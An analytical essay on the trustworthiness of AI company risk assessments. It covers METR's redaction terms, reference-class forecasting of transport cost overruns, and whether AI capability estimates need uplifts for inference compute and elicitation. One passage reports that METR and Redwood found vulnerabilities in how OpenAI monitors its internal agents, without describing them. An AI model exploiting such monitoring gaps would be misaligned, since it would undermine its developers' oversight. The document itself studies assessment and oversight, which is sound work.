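Readers have to guess what the redacted evidence would show. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that it published only the part of its argument it was allowed to make, and that the full case is stronger. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to interpret it as a whole. A sceptic could therefore suppose that the redacted evidence was weak, though that would be just as hard to prove.

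Most people will never read far enough to reach the redactions. AP (2026) opened its story by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". Someone who reads only that sentence won't know that the estimate is about well-specified tasks or that it could plausibly be a factor of 1.3 or 3.

### METR's earlier terms

METR had worked under different terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. METR sent them a draft as notice one week before the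 planned publication date. It made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a cut only if it judged the cut highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Each company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the release of its information.

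A company's undisclosed withdrawal can mislead readers even if every sentence in the report is true. Suppose ten companies join, three have serious faults, and two of those three withdraw. The published report then covers eight companies, one of which has a serious fault, so the apparent fault rate falls from 30% to 12.5%. Nothing suggests that this happened in METR's pilot, but the terms would have allowed it.

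METR acknowledged that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it depends on good relations with the companies. It said it also sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. Dropping weak unflattering claims is good practice, but it biases a report in the client's favour unless the assessor holds flattering claims to the same standard.

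In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published a report on how OpenAI monitors its internal agents. It raised a different editorial problem because attackers could have used its findings. The two groups found vulnerabilities during a three-week exercise inside OpenAI. Bot Mutiny's summary states that they were describing the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI said that it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR had not verified this. Giving a cut-off date and attributing the company's reply to the company lets a client respond without rewriting the findings, and shows readers which statements outsiders have checked.

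By November, METR had a clearer right to tell readers about redactions, but it also faced much heavier ones. In May it could write that, except where noted, nothing the companies removed was important to its conclusions. Deeper access probably explains part of the difference. An assessor who can only query a public model sees no confidential information and has nothing to redact, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how much a client interfered.

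A report with no redactions can also leave out a great deal. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers Anthropic's February risk report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked it to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

### When a trade secret is also evidence of risk

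Anthropic says it withholds some information because malicious actors could use it, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. It described its cuts to METR's November report as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

That is a serious argument on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. If AI development is already speeding up, publishing the methods behind it would help other companies speed up too. Redaction is also usually better than restricting access. A company that can't remove a secret from the report may decide not to show it to the assessor at all, and the assessor can't list evidence it never saw. Access is already disputed at OpenAI, which signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice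 of assessors but argued that the agreements gave them less than the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, a competitor could use an estimate of algorithmic progress to judge how much it might gain from better methods, while a regulator could use it to judge how soon dangerous capabilities might arrive. When the client alone decides what to cut, it decides which of those uses matters more. If it is preparing to sell shares, it also has a reason to treat embarrassing information as confidential.

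A justified cut can still deprive readers of something they need, so they have to ask separately whether it was *necessary* and whether it was *material*. A cut is material if the conclusion would change, or lose much of its support, without the removed evidence. Readers can't judge that themselves, but an assessor with the right to flag material cuts can tell them.

That right is valuable even when the assessor has nothing to flag. Suppose that one report in five has a material cut. If assessors may not mention cuts, readers should assume a 20% chance that any given report has one. If assessors can flag material cuts and do so nine times out of ten, the chance that an unflagged report contains one is

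(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

If assessors flag only half of the material cuts, perhaps because they worry about losing future access, the chance rises to about 11%. An assessor's silence is therefore less reassuring when the assessor is reluctant to complain.

Readers can judge whether a cut was necessary by asking whether the client could have published something less precise instead. A company might hide the exact gain from a new training method but let the assessor write that it was "between two and five times". It might hide how it plans to overcome a bottleneck but let the assessor say how serious the bottleneck is. An assessor could also report whether the hidden evidence made it more or less worried than the published evidence did, without revealing any technique. Secrets also lose value with age, so a client could agree to release some of the missing material after a fixed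 period.

METR's November report handles the first question well, because readers know that the cuts were material and what kinds of evidence are missing. The second is harder to answer because, although the missing evidence plausibly contains trade secrets, outsiders can't tell whether rougher figures would have protected Anthropic just as well. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them in exchange for getting the report, and he suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, so mild criticism from METR isn't strong evidence that the cuts were necessary.

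## Correcting an estimate by the record of similar cases

It is hard to find out whether an estimate was too low because the sponsor was optimistic, dishonest or just the winner of a competition for the lowest price, so governments have looked for a correction that works whatever the cause. *Reference-class forecasting* adjusts a new estimate by the errors in the estimates for a reference class, a set of comparable finished projects.

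### The outside view

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the idea in 1979. People who plan a project usually take an *inside view*, listing its parts, estimating each one and adding up the estimates. Someone who takes the *outside view* ignores those details and asks how similar projects turned out.

In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Flyvbjerg retells the story of Kahneman's team, which was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that they would need between 18 and 30 months. One of them asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The expert had already known the record but hadn't thought to use it.

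Kahneman and Tversky's correction pulls the estimate towards the average of the class and widens the range around it. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = m + r(e − m),

where e is the planners' estimate, m is the average outcome in the class, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well past estimates told cheap projects from expensive ones. Suppose past tram lines cost £30 million per kilometre on average, the planners of a new line expect £20 million, and r is 0.6. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.6 × (20 − 30) = £24 million per kilometre. If past estimates had been worthless, r would be 0 and the planners should simply use the average.

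### From past overruns to a budget

Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for transport projects. It uses the percentage errors in past estimates instead of past costs.

1. Choose a class of finished projects that is large enough for statistics but similar enough to the new project to be informative. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance for the Department for Transport asks for at least 10 projects. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, recommend starting with 20 to 30.
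2. Calculate each project's overrun as a percentage of its estimate at the decision to build, in fixed prices, and rank the overruns from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what chance of exceeding the new budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that matches that chance and add it to the new estimate as an optimism-bias uplift.

As a formula,

B = C × (1 + uₚ),

where B is the budget, C is the base estimate (the sponsor's own figure before correction), and uₚ is the overrun at the pth percentile. This means that p% of the projects in the class had an overrun of uₚ or less. If the new project is typical of its class, the chance that it will cost more than B is (100 − p)%.

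The 2004 guidance drew on 252 projects in Europe and North America, mostly from the database behind the overrun figures described earlier.

| Type of project | Past projects (British) | 50th percentile | 60th | 70th | 80th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 (128) | 15% | 24% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail, including trams | 46 (3) | 40% | 45% | 51% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 (4) | 23% | 26% | 34% | 55% | 83% |

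Suppose a city estimates that a metro line will cost £300 million. If its funder accepts a 50% chance of an overrun, the budget is 300 × 1.40 = £420 million. If the funder accepts only a 20% chance, the budget is 300 × 1.57 = £471 million. The guidance mistakenly gives £504 million for the second case, which matches the 68% uplift for the 90th percentile.

Flyvbjerg recommends the 50th percentile for a funder with many projects, because savings on some can pay for overruns on others, and the 80th or 90th for a project with no other source of money. The first recommendation works only if overruns are spread evenly around the median. A few very large overruns pull the average above the median, and a funder with many projects has to cover the average. Bridges and tunnels in the 2002 study overran by 34% on average, while the median uplift here is 23%. The two samples differ slightly, but a ministry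 that budgeted for ten £100 million bridges at the median would set aside £1.23 billion and could expect to pay about £1.34 billion.

Critics have called the uplift a "contingency on a contingency", because many sponsors already allow for the unexpected in their estimates. Flyvbjerg answers that past sponsors did this too, and their projects still overran. His guidance therefore adds the uplift to a normal budget with its normal contingency. But he couldn't establish how much contingency the old budgets contained, so a sponsor who has been unusually cautious may budget for the same risk twice.

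### The Treasury's sliding scale

Britain already had another set of uplifts. The engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald (2002) reviewed 50 large public projects for the Treasury and found an average cost overrun of 38%. The Treasury put the results into the Green Book, its manual for appraising public spending. The *Supplementary Green Book Guidance* gives an upper and a lower uplift for each type of project.

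| Type of project | Upper uplift on capital cost | Lower uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 24% | 2% |
| Non-standard buildings | 51% | 4% |
| Standard civil engineering | 44% | 3% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 66% | 6% |
| Equipment and development, such as IT systems | 200% | 10% |

A sponsor starts with the upper figure and reduces it by showing that it is managing the risks. Mott MacDonald had divided the optimism bias of each type of project among its causes. For non-standard civil engineering, an inadequate business case accounts for 35% of the bias, poor information about the project for 9%, the site for 5%, and so on to 100%. The reduced uplift is

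u = U × (1 − Σ wᵢmᵢ),

where U is the upper uplift, wᵢ is the share of the bias due to cause i, and mᵢ is how far the sponsor has dealt with that cause, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The uplift should not go below the lower figure.

On a £300 million non-standard project, the upper uplift of 66% gives a budget of £498 million. If the sponsor convinces the appraiser that its business case is fully adequate, the uplift falls to 66% × 0.65 ≈ 43%, and the budget falls by £69 million to £429 million.

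It makes sense to reduce uplifts as planning advances. An early uplift is a general allowance for surprises that nobody has identified. Once engineers have surveyed the ground and priced the extra foundations, the base estimate includes that cost, and a full uplift would count it twice. The weak point is mᵢ, a judgement about whether precautions will work, which the sponsor usually makes before any of them has been tested.

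The Treasury's percentages also rest on less evidence than Flyvbjerg's. The non-standard civil engineering class contained 13 projects, and the standard class only three, all of them roads. Mott MacDonald did not publish the distributions, so a sponsor can't tell how likely an overrun still is after a 66% uplift. The 66% and Flyvbjerg's 40% for rail could both be right, because Mott MacDonald often measured overruns from an earlier estimate, and earlier estimates are usually further off.

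### Edinburgh's trams

Edinburgh was the first place to use a reference-class forecast in practice, according to *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013). In 2004 an independent reviewer corrected the promoter's estimate for a proposed second tram line. The corrected estimate was £357 million with a 50% chance of an overrun, or £400 million with a 20% chance. Dividing £357 million by 1.40 and £400 million by 1.57 gives the same base estimate, about £255 million.

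The city later planned a different first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, and its planners gradually abandoned the correction. Flyvbjerg and Budzier traced the changes for a public inquiry. In 2005 the planners classed the tram as standard civil engineering, although the guidance put light rail in the non-standard group. That lowered the starting uplift from 66% to 44%. They then cut it to 24% because they had made progress "to varying degrees" in managing 237 identified risks. The engineering firm Arup had warned about the way they averaged these improvements. In 2006 the planners dropped the uplift and relied on their own analysis of the project's risks.

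In the table, the 2005 and 2006 base estimates assume that the planners applied their percentages to the whole base.

| Date | Total | Allowance for risk and optimism bias | Base estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | £484m | £94m | £390m |
| 2006 | £500m | £54m | £446m |
| 2007 | £498m | £49m | £449m |
| 2008, after contract negotiations | £512m | £31m | £481m |

The base estimate rose by £91 million while the total rose by only £28 million, because the allowance shrank by two-thirds. Part of that reduction may be legitimate, since known costs should replace general allowances as a design matures. But the allowance would also shrink if the planners were trying to keep the total close to the £500 million that the Scottish Government had offered. According to an appraisal from December 2006, a cost increase had reduced the risk allowance from 16% to 12%, but an increase in a known cost should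 not reduce the allowance for unknown problems.

The planners defended their figures by calculating that an allowance of 15% of construction costs gave a 90% chance of staying within budget. In the 2004 table, a rail project needs an allowance of 68% for the same chance. They also argued that their allowance was larger than the official formula required at that stage, which was the average expected cost of the identified risks plus 6% of the resulting total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier applied the formula to the tram's two phases together and found that it required £72.6 million, while the planners had allowed £51.6 million.

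The Edinburgh tram overran by 52% in real terms. On the £512 million budget, that would come to about £780 million, and the line that opened in 2014 stopped short of Newhaven. Applying the rail uplift at the 50th percentile would have given a budget of £717 million, which was still too low, while the 80th percentile would have given £804 million, enough to cover the cost.

One overrun can't prove that a 90% forecast was wrong, because one project in ten should exceed such a forecast. Flyvbjerg also had a stake in the verdict, because he wrote the guidance he faulted the planners for not using. Still, the overrun was not exceptional. It falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles of the 2004 rail class, and among the 63 light-rail projects in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data, only those that overran by 143% or more counted as outliers.

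The tram might still have seemed worth building after the correction. The 2007 business case valued its benefits at £592 million and its costs at £335 million in present values, a ratio of 1.77. If costs had been 57% higher, the ratio would have been 1.13, so benefits would still have exceeded costs. But the government and the city council had promised only £545 million, £259 million less than the £804 million budget. Before signing the contracts, they would have had to find more money, shorten the line or cancel it.

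### The official figures since 2004

The Department for Transport kept Flyvbjerg's data for a long time but applied it in stages. Its rail guidance of December 2015 required an uplift of 66% when a sponsor first defined a project, 40% when it chose between options and 6% once the design was well developed. Flyvbjerg and Budzier objected that the 40% came from overruns measured at the final decision to build, which comes after the choice of option. They also thought 6% was too low and had no support in the data. In a larger and newer set of rail projects, they found that typical projects had become less risky since 2004 but the bad ones had become worse, as the 40th percentile of overruns had fallen and the 80th had risen.

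The Department for Transport has since commissioned new curves from the consultancy Oxford Global Projects. Four academics reviewed the research in January 2021, in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*. The curves are now in a workbook in the Department's transport analysis guidance (*TAG*), where sponsors can look up the uplift for any chance of an overrun, as they could with the 2004 table. The guidance on costs has continued to change, and the current edition of *TAG unit A1-2 scheme costs* replaced one from May 2024. The 2004 percentages help explain the method, but a sponsor shouldn't apply them to a new railway.

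The Treasury published a new edition of *The Green Book* in 2026. Its generic uplifts are still available, but the *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells appraisers to use them only when they lack better data.

### Did estimates become more accurate?

The most direct test so far compares projects before and after Britain made the method compulsory in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, studied 39 large British transport projects approved after that date and 68 American ones whose sponsors used computer simulations of risk instead. The British government budgeted for a 50% chance of staying within the estimate, and the American government for a 70% chance.

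| | Average overrun | Standard deviation (percentage points) | Finished within budget | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 39 projects | 5.3% | 39.7 | 62% | 50% |
| United States, 68 projects | 7.7% | 27.2 | 53% | 70% |

Park concludes that the method delivered what its supporters had promised, but overstates the improvement by comparing the British overrun of 5% with the 38% that Mott MacDonald had found before 2003. Mott MacDonald included buildings and IT systems and often measured overruns from earlier estimates, while 35 of Park's 39 British projects were roads. The 20% average overrun for roads in Flyvbjerg's 2002 study is a fairer baseline.

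A fall in the average overrun from 20% to 5% is about what the uplift alone would produce. If actual costs used to average 1.20 times the estimate, and sponsors now add the median road uplift of 15%, the average overrun becomes 1.20/1.15 − 1 ≈ 4%. The British roads in Park's study overran by an average of 4.7%. The lower average helps anyone setting budgets, but it doesn't show that the underlying estimates improved. The spread also didn't shrink. British overruns ranged from −58% to +176%, with about the same standard deviation as the full 2002 sample. An uplift raises every estimate by the same percentage, so it can remove the average error while leaving individual projects as unpredictable as before.

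The American comparison is also weaker than it looks. The average overruns are similar, and the difference becomes statistically significant only after Park raises the British budgets to the level that would have given a 70% chance of success. The American projects clearly missed their target, but the British success rate of 62% (24 of 39 projects) could easily be luck. If each project had an even chance, at least 24 would finish within budget about 10% of the time.

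The Department for Transport reached a similar conclusion about railways. Research it commissioned found that costs rose by only 7% on average between planning stages, after accounting for the uplifts and contingencies in use at the time. This suggests the uplifts were roughly the right size, though the Department was judging its own policy.

Results elsewhere are more mixed. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 articles. The team includes a former co-author of Flyvbjerg's and a critic of the method, and it found substantial support for the method but also several failures:

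- Among 420 public buildings in Turkey, corrected forecasts were the most accurate before the design stage. Other statistical methods did better once designs existed.
- In tests on construction projects, the method beat two standard techniques only when the reference class closely resembled the new project.
- A study of 110 transport projects in Iceland saw no pressing need for the method, because the existing forecasts were already fairly accurate.
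- On Denmark's national railway-signalling programme, the subject of Tim Themsen's *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, the method did not improve the estimates. Themsen argued that people with their own interests still produced the figures.

Park points out that most tests apply the method to projects that are already finished. This can show whether a corrected figure would have been closer to the truth, but not how sponsors would have behaved if they had expected the correction. A method that works on old data may fail once sponsors learn to work around it.

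### Ways around the uplift

Sponsors can first influence the correction by choosing the class of past projects used for comparison. Edinburgh's planners gained 22 percentage points by comparing a tram with three roads. The 2004 guidance treats a guided bus on rubber wheels as a road scheme, with an uplift of 32% at the 80th percentile, and one on tracks as a railway, with an uplift of 57%. A sponsor can also insist that its project is unique and build its own small class from projects that went well.

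Flyvbjerg replies that data, not the sponsor, should determine the class. He pooled different kinds of railway because their overruns did not differ significantly, and he and Budzier later found that light rail resembled other rail too. Fixed classes leave less room for argument, but a test on a small sample can easily miss a real difference. The 2004 guidance compared three British railways with 43 foreign ones, found no significant difference (p = 0.88) and noted that the result might depend on the small number of cases. No class size is perfect, either. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues describe, narrower classes gave more accurate forecasts but less reliable ones, because fewer projects remained in each.

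Early reductions are harder to police because honest sponsors need them too. In 2004 Flyvbjerg wanted reductions only where there was firm evidence, such as a cost per mile visibly higher than on earlier projects, which would suggest that the sponsor had priced the risks. Once construction starts, he suggested shrinking the uplift in proportion to the money spent, so that a 40% uplift becomes 28% after a sponsor has spent 30% of the budget. This rule removes the sponsor's discretion, but it assumes that risk falls in proportion to spending. There is no such rule before construction, and Cantarelli and colleagues note that nobody has worked out how large a cut a given amount of risk management justifies.

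The most serious problem may be that sponsors lower the base estimate in anticipation of the uplift. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which Flyvbjerg co-wrote, argues that the method resists deception because it relies on the real outcomes of past projects instead of manipulated estimates of the new one. This is only partly true of a percentage uplift, because it multiplies the sponsor's own figure. If a sponsor knows that the ministry will add 57% and wants a budget of £300 million, it can submit an estimate of £191 million.

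Such a sponsor may be able to succeed repeatedly, although the usual reply is that it can do so only once, because its overrun joins the reference class and raises later uplifts. Suppose that every line costs £140 million and every sponsor wants a budget of £100 million. Sponsors first submit £100 million and overrun by 40%, so the ministry adds 40% to later estimates. They then submit £71 million, which the uplift raises to £100 million, and overrun their base estimate by 96%. The ministry raises the uplift to 96%, and they submit £51 million. The uplift grows in every round, but the approved budget stays at £100 million. In practice the uplift would rise even more slowly, because old projects stay in the class and new ones take years to finish.

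Park's results suggest that British road sponsors didn't cut their estimates on a large scale to offset the uplift. If they had cut them enough to cancel it, their average overrun would have stayed near 20%. Road sponsors may have less reason to try this than rail sponsors, who compete harder for money, but Park's sample contains too few railways to draw conclusions about them. Flyvbjerg wrote in 2006 that the method had little potential where political pressure was the main cause of error, but Kahneman told Park in 2015 that it could reduce every kind of bias if independent agencies carried out the check.

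Kahneman and Tversky's original correction is harder to manipulate because it gives the planners' figure less weight. In the earlier example, a sponsor who cut its estimate by 10%, from £20 million to £18 million per kilometre, would lower the corrected estimate by only 5%, from £24 million to £22.8 million. A reviewer can also compare the base estimate with past costs per kilometre before adding any uplift, and question it if it is unusually low.

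Finally, a project team may spend the uplift because it is available. Engineers who know they have £171 million on top of a £300 million estimate may agree to a grander station or bargain less hard with contractors. Finishing within the uplifted budget is therefore weak evidence that the uplift was necessary. The extra spending also enters the record as a cost, which can then be used to justify the same uplift next time.

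Flyvbjerg anticipated this in 2004, when he recommended that local authorities pay part of any cost increase. He and others have since argued for withholding allowances from the project team until a risk materialises. In the metro example, the ministry might give the team £420 million and hold back the remaining £51 million. This should help, but a ministry can also go wrong by giving too little. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that politicians will readily accept a budget that rises from $1 billion to $1.68 billion after the estimate is supposedly complete. They suspect that a compromise increase of 20% or 30% could be the worst outcome, since it may be too small to cover the likely overrun but large enough to encourage extras.

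### The same percentage for honest and dishonest sponsors

An uplift can be right on average even if nobody knows why past estimates were too low. In the earlier competition between five tram lines, the ministry picked a line that was honestly estimated at £1.0 billion but cost £1.4 billion. If past winners had also overrun by 40%, adding 40% to every estimate would have given the ministry the right budget without changing its choice. The same uplift would have worked if the sponsor had been too optimistic or had lied.

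For the same reason, an uplift can't show who lied. Suppose two cities each submit an estimate of £100 million for a new line. One has been careful, and its line will cost £110 million. The other has hidden the price of a difficult tunnel, and its line will cost £170 million. Past projects overran by 40% on average, so the ministry budgets £140 million for each, and the two lines still look equally expensive. The total of £280 million is exactly right, but the careful city gets £30 million more than it needs and the other gets £30 million less.

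If the ministry can afford only lines that cost less than £130 million, it will reject both, including one that it should have built. Cantarelli and colleagues summarise a similar result from a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Correcting the estimates would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also others whose benefits exceeded their costs, and the projects as a whole would have performed no better economically.

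A uniform uplift can discourage honest estimates. Once the careful city learns that the ministry will add 40% however well the city prepares its figures, it has a reason to leave something out next time. To treat the two cities differently, the ministry would need evidence about each estimate, such as a price for the same line from someone neither city had hired.

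## Whether AI estimates can be corrected in the same way

Reference-class forecasting can work for railways and roads because the record of past projects meets five conditions, at least roughly:

1. *There are many comparable past estimates.* The British uplifts for roads drew on 172 of them.
2. *Each estimate has an outturn.* Someone eventually adds up the bills.
3. *The errors have a common unit.* A 40% overrun means much the same for a £50 million tram line as for a £5 billion railway.
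4. *The errors stay similar over time.* Otherwise old projects are a poor guide to the next one.
5. *The errors lean in a known direction.* Adding 40% to every estimate does little good if half of them were already too high.

Users of AI assessments might want to correct three kinds of estimate in this way: the probability that a model will cause serious harm, forecasts of how fast AI will improve, and measurements of what a particular model can do. Only the measurements come close to meeting the conditions.

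### The probability of serious harm

The harms that worry AI developers most have not happened. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers events that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In it, OpenAI accepts that it may need safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". An assessor can estimate the probability of such an event, but has no past cases to show how wrong such estimates usually are.

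Years without a catastrophe do little to show whether a developer's risk estimate was too low. If a developer estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe, but the true chance is 1 in 100, there is still a 74% chance that 30 similar models will all pass without one (0.99³⁰), compared with 97% if the estimate was right. Ruling out a chance above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 models without a catastrophe.

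Prevention makes it harder to check past estimates against outcomes. If an assessor warns that criminals could use a model to attack hospitals, and the developer then blocks such requests, the absence of attacks doesn't show that the warning was exaggerated, because it may have been right about the model without the block.

Developers therefore rely on capability thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum considers particularly useful for risks that have not yet materialised. Assessors can measure capability now, along with some other steps on the way to a disaster. If an assessor estimates that attackers will need 200 hours to get past a model's safeguards, someone can later compare that with the time the first successful attacker took. A record of the errors in such estimates would improve parts of a risk estimate, but nobody could use it to work out how often a capable model with broken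 safeguards leads to a catastrophe.

### Forecasts of progress

Forecasts can be checked against what later happened, and recent forecasts have often been far too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions, including his own from a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025.

| What the forecast was about | Forecaster | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outturn so far |
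|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

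Todd expected faster AI progress than most of the panel, so the typical FrontierMath forecast was further off than his. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey, where more than 1,000 AI researchers forecast when AI would solve an open mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize. Their median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

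Forecasts of AI progress have not all erred in the same direction, so raising every one would make some of them worse. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd found that company leaders had also been slightly too optimistic. His own revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high, and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP by now. An uplift would have to depend on who made the forecast and what it was about, which leaves few past cases of each kind to base it on.

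A percentage correction can also produce impossible scores. The FrontierMath score of 94% was 194% above Todd's forecast of 32%, and raising a forecast of 60% by 194% gives 176%. Correcting the odds instead keeps the result below 100%. The forecast of 32% means odds of about 0.47 to 1, and the score of 94% means odds of about 15.7 to 1, so the correction multiplies the odds by 33 and turns 60% into 98%. But it would turn almost any middling forecast into a score near 100%, which is not much use for planning.

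Even a hundred forecasts from the same 18 months would provide much less evidence than a hundred railways. Todd attributes many of his early errors to one uncertainty, whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. It did, so many of his forecasts were too low at once, and many would have been too high if progress had slowed. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, so an uplift based on his early errors might now be too large.

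### First scores and later scores

A capability measurement can be checked against a later result if someone tests the same model again. If an assessor tests a model in March and another team gets a higher score from it in December with better tools, the difference is equivalent to a cost overrun. Unlike a railway's final accounts, the second score may not be the last, because people can keep finding better techniques. A reference class would therefore need a fixed date for the comparison, such as a year after release.

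An early attempt to measure these gains dealt with models that are now very old. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways to improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. They compared the gains in a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*:

gain = C′/C,

where C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is what a developer would have needed to reach the improved score without the new technique. If a model with a browser does as well as one trained with five times the computing power and no browser, the gain is 5.

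Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues studied had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. The extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They took their data from other people's papers and had little confidence in any single figure. Gains also varied enormously between tests. Training on human feedback improved instruction-following as much as using more than 3,900 times the computing power would have, but it gave no gain on many other language tests.

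Those figures would be a poor basis for an uplift today. Researchers seldom publish techniques that fail, so the average is probably too high. Developers also now build step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their models before release. Adding the 2023 gains to a 2026 score would therefore count some improvements twice, just as a full uplift counts risks twice when a sponsor has already included them in its cost estimate.

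The best recent measurements compare the same models on small and large budgets, usually counted in tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the company Irregular tested models this way on cybersecurity tasks. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models released since November 2025 benefited more than older ones.

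A later report, AISI's *More compute, more capability*, expresses the difference as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the leading models' horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because AISI gives the longest task in that test suite as 12 hours.

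Other subjects respond very differently. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models more inference compute than evaluators normally use.

| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
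| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

A single uplift for all AI tests would be wrong. Even within FrontierMath's sample of only 12 problems, the spread was almost as large as the average gain. The starting point matters as much as it does for railways. The gains on the two software tests look tiny because the typical budgets were already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the same tests when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

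The scoring also explains part of the upward direction. McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, so more attempts could never lower its score. This method suits a test of danger if an attacker can tell which attempt worked. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most of the tests.

The size of the errors also changes over time. AISI found that the time horizons of models released over the past year rose about 60% more steeply when it measured them with 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. If the horizon measured with 2.5 million tokens doubled every six months, the multiplier needed to correct it would grow by a factor of 2^(0.6 × 2) ≈ 2.3 in a year, for example from 7 to about 16. A multiplier based on last year's models would therefore be much too small.

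At the other extreme, a test can be so easy that an error doesn't show up in the scores. Two recent models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's suite even with the small budget. A model that scores 98% at first can gain only two points, even if it could do much more on harder tasks.

If a test's budget was too small, an assessor can run it again with a larger one, whereas a transport ministry can't build a tram line twice to check its estimate. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and none cost more than $60. Direct testing is better than an uplift wherever it is possible. An uplift is more useful for gains that nobody can test yet, such as those from tools invented after release, or for work that an outside assessor has no time to do.

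### Safety margins in developers' policies

A safety margin is a form of uplift. If a developer adds m points to a model's score s and requires safeguards when s + m reaches a threshold T, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold to T − m. With a threshold of 50% and a margin of 14 points, the developer must apply safeguards once the model scores 36%.

Anthropic's safety policy once called for a numerical margin, a sixfold "scaling buffer" in the 2023 version, so that tests would give a warning well before a larger model reached a dangerous threshold. According to the policy's history (Anthropic, 2026), a review in October 2024 found that the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, though the company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. If the gains Davidson and colleagues found were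 typical, one good technique could have used up most or all of a sixfold buffer on the tasks it improved.

Anthropic then dropped the number. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. The current policy relies on written arguments in the company's risk reports. The other large developers also leave the size of the margin to judgement:

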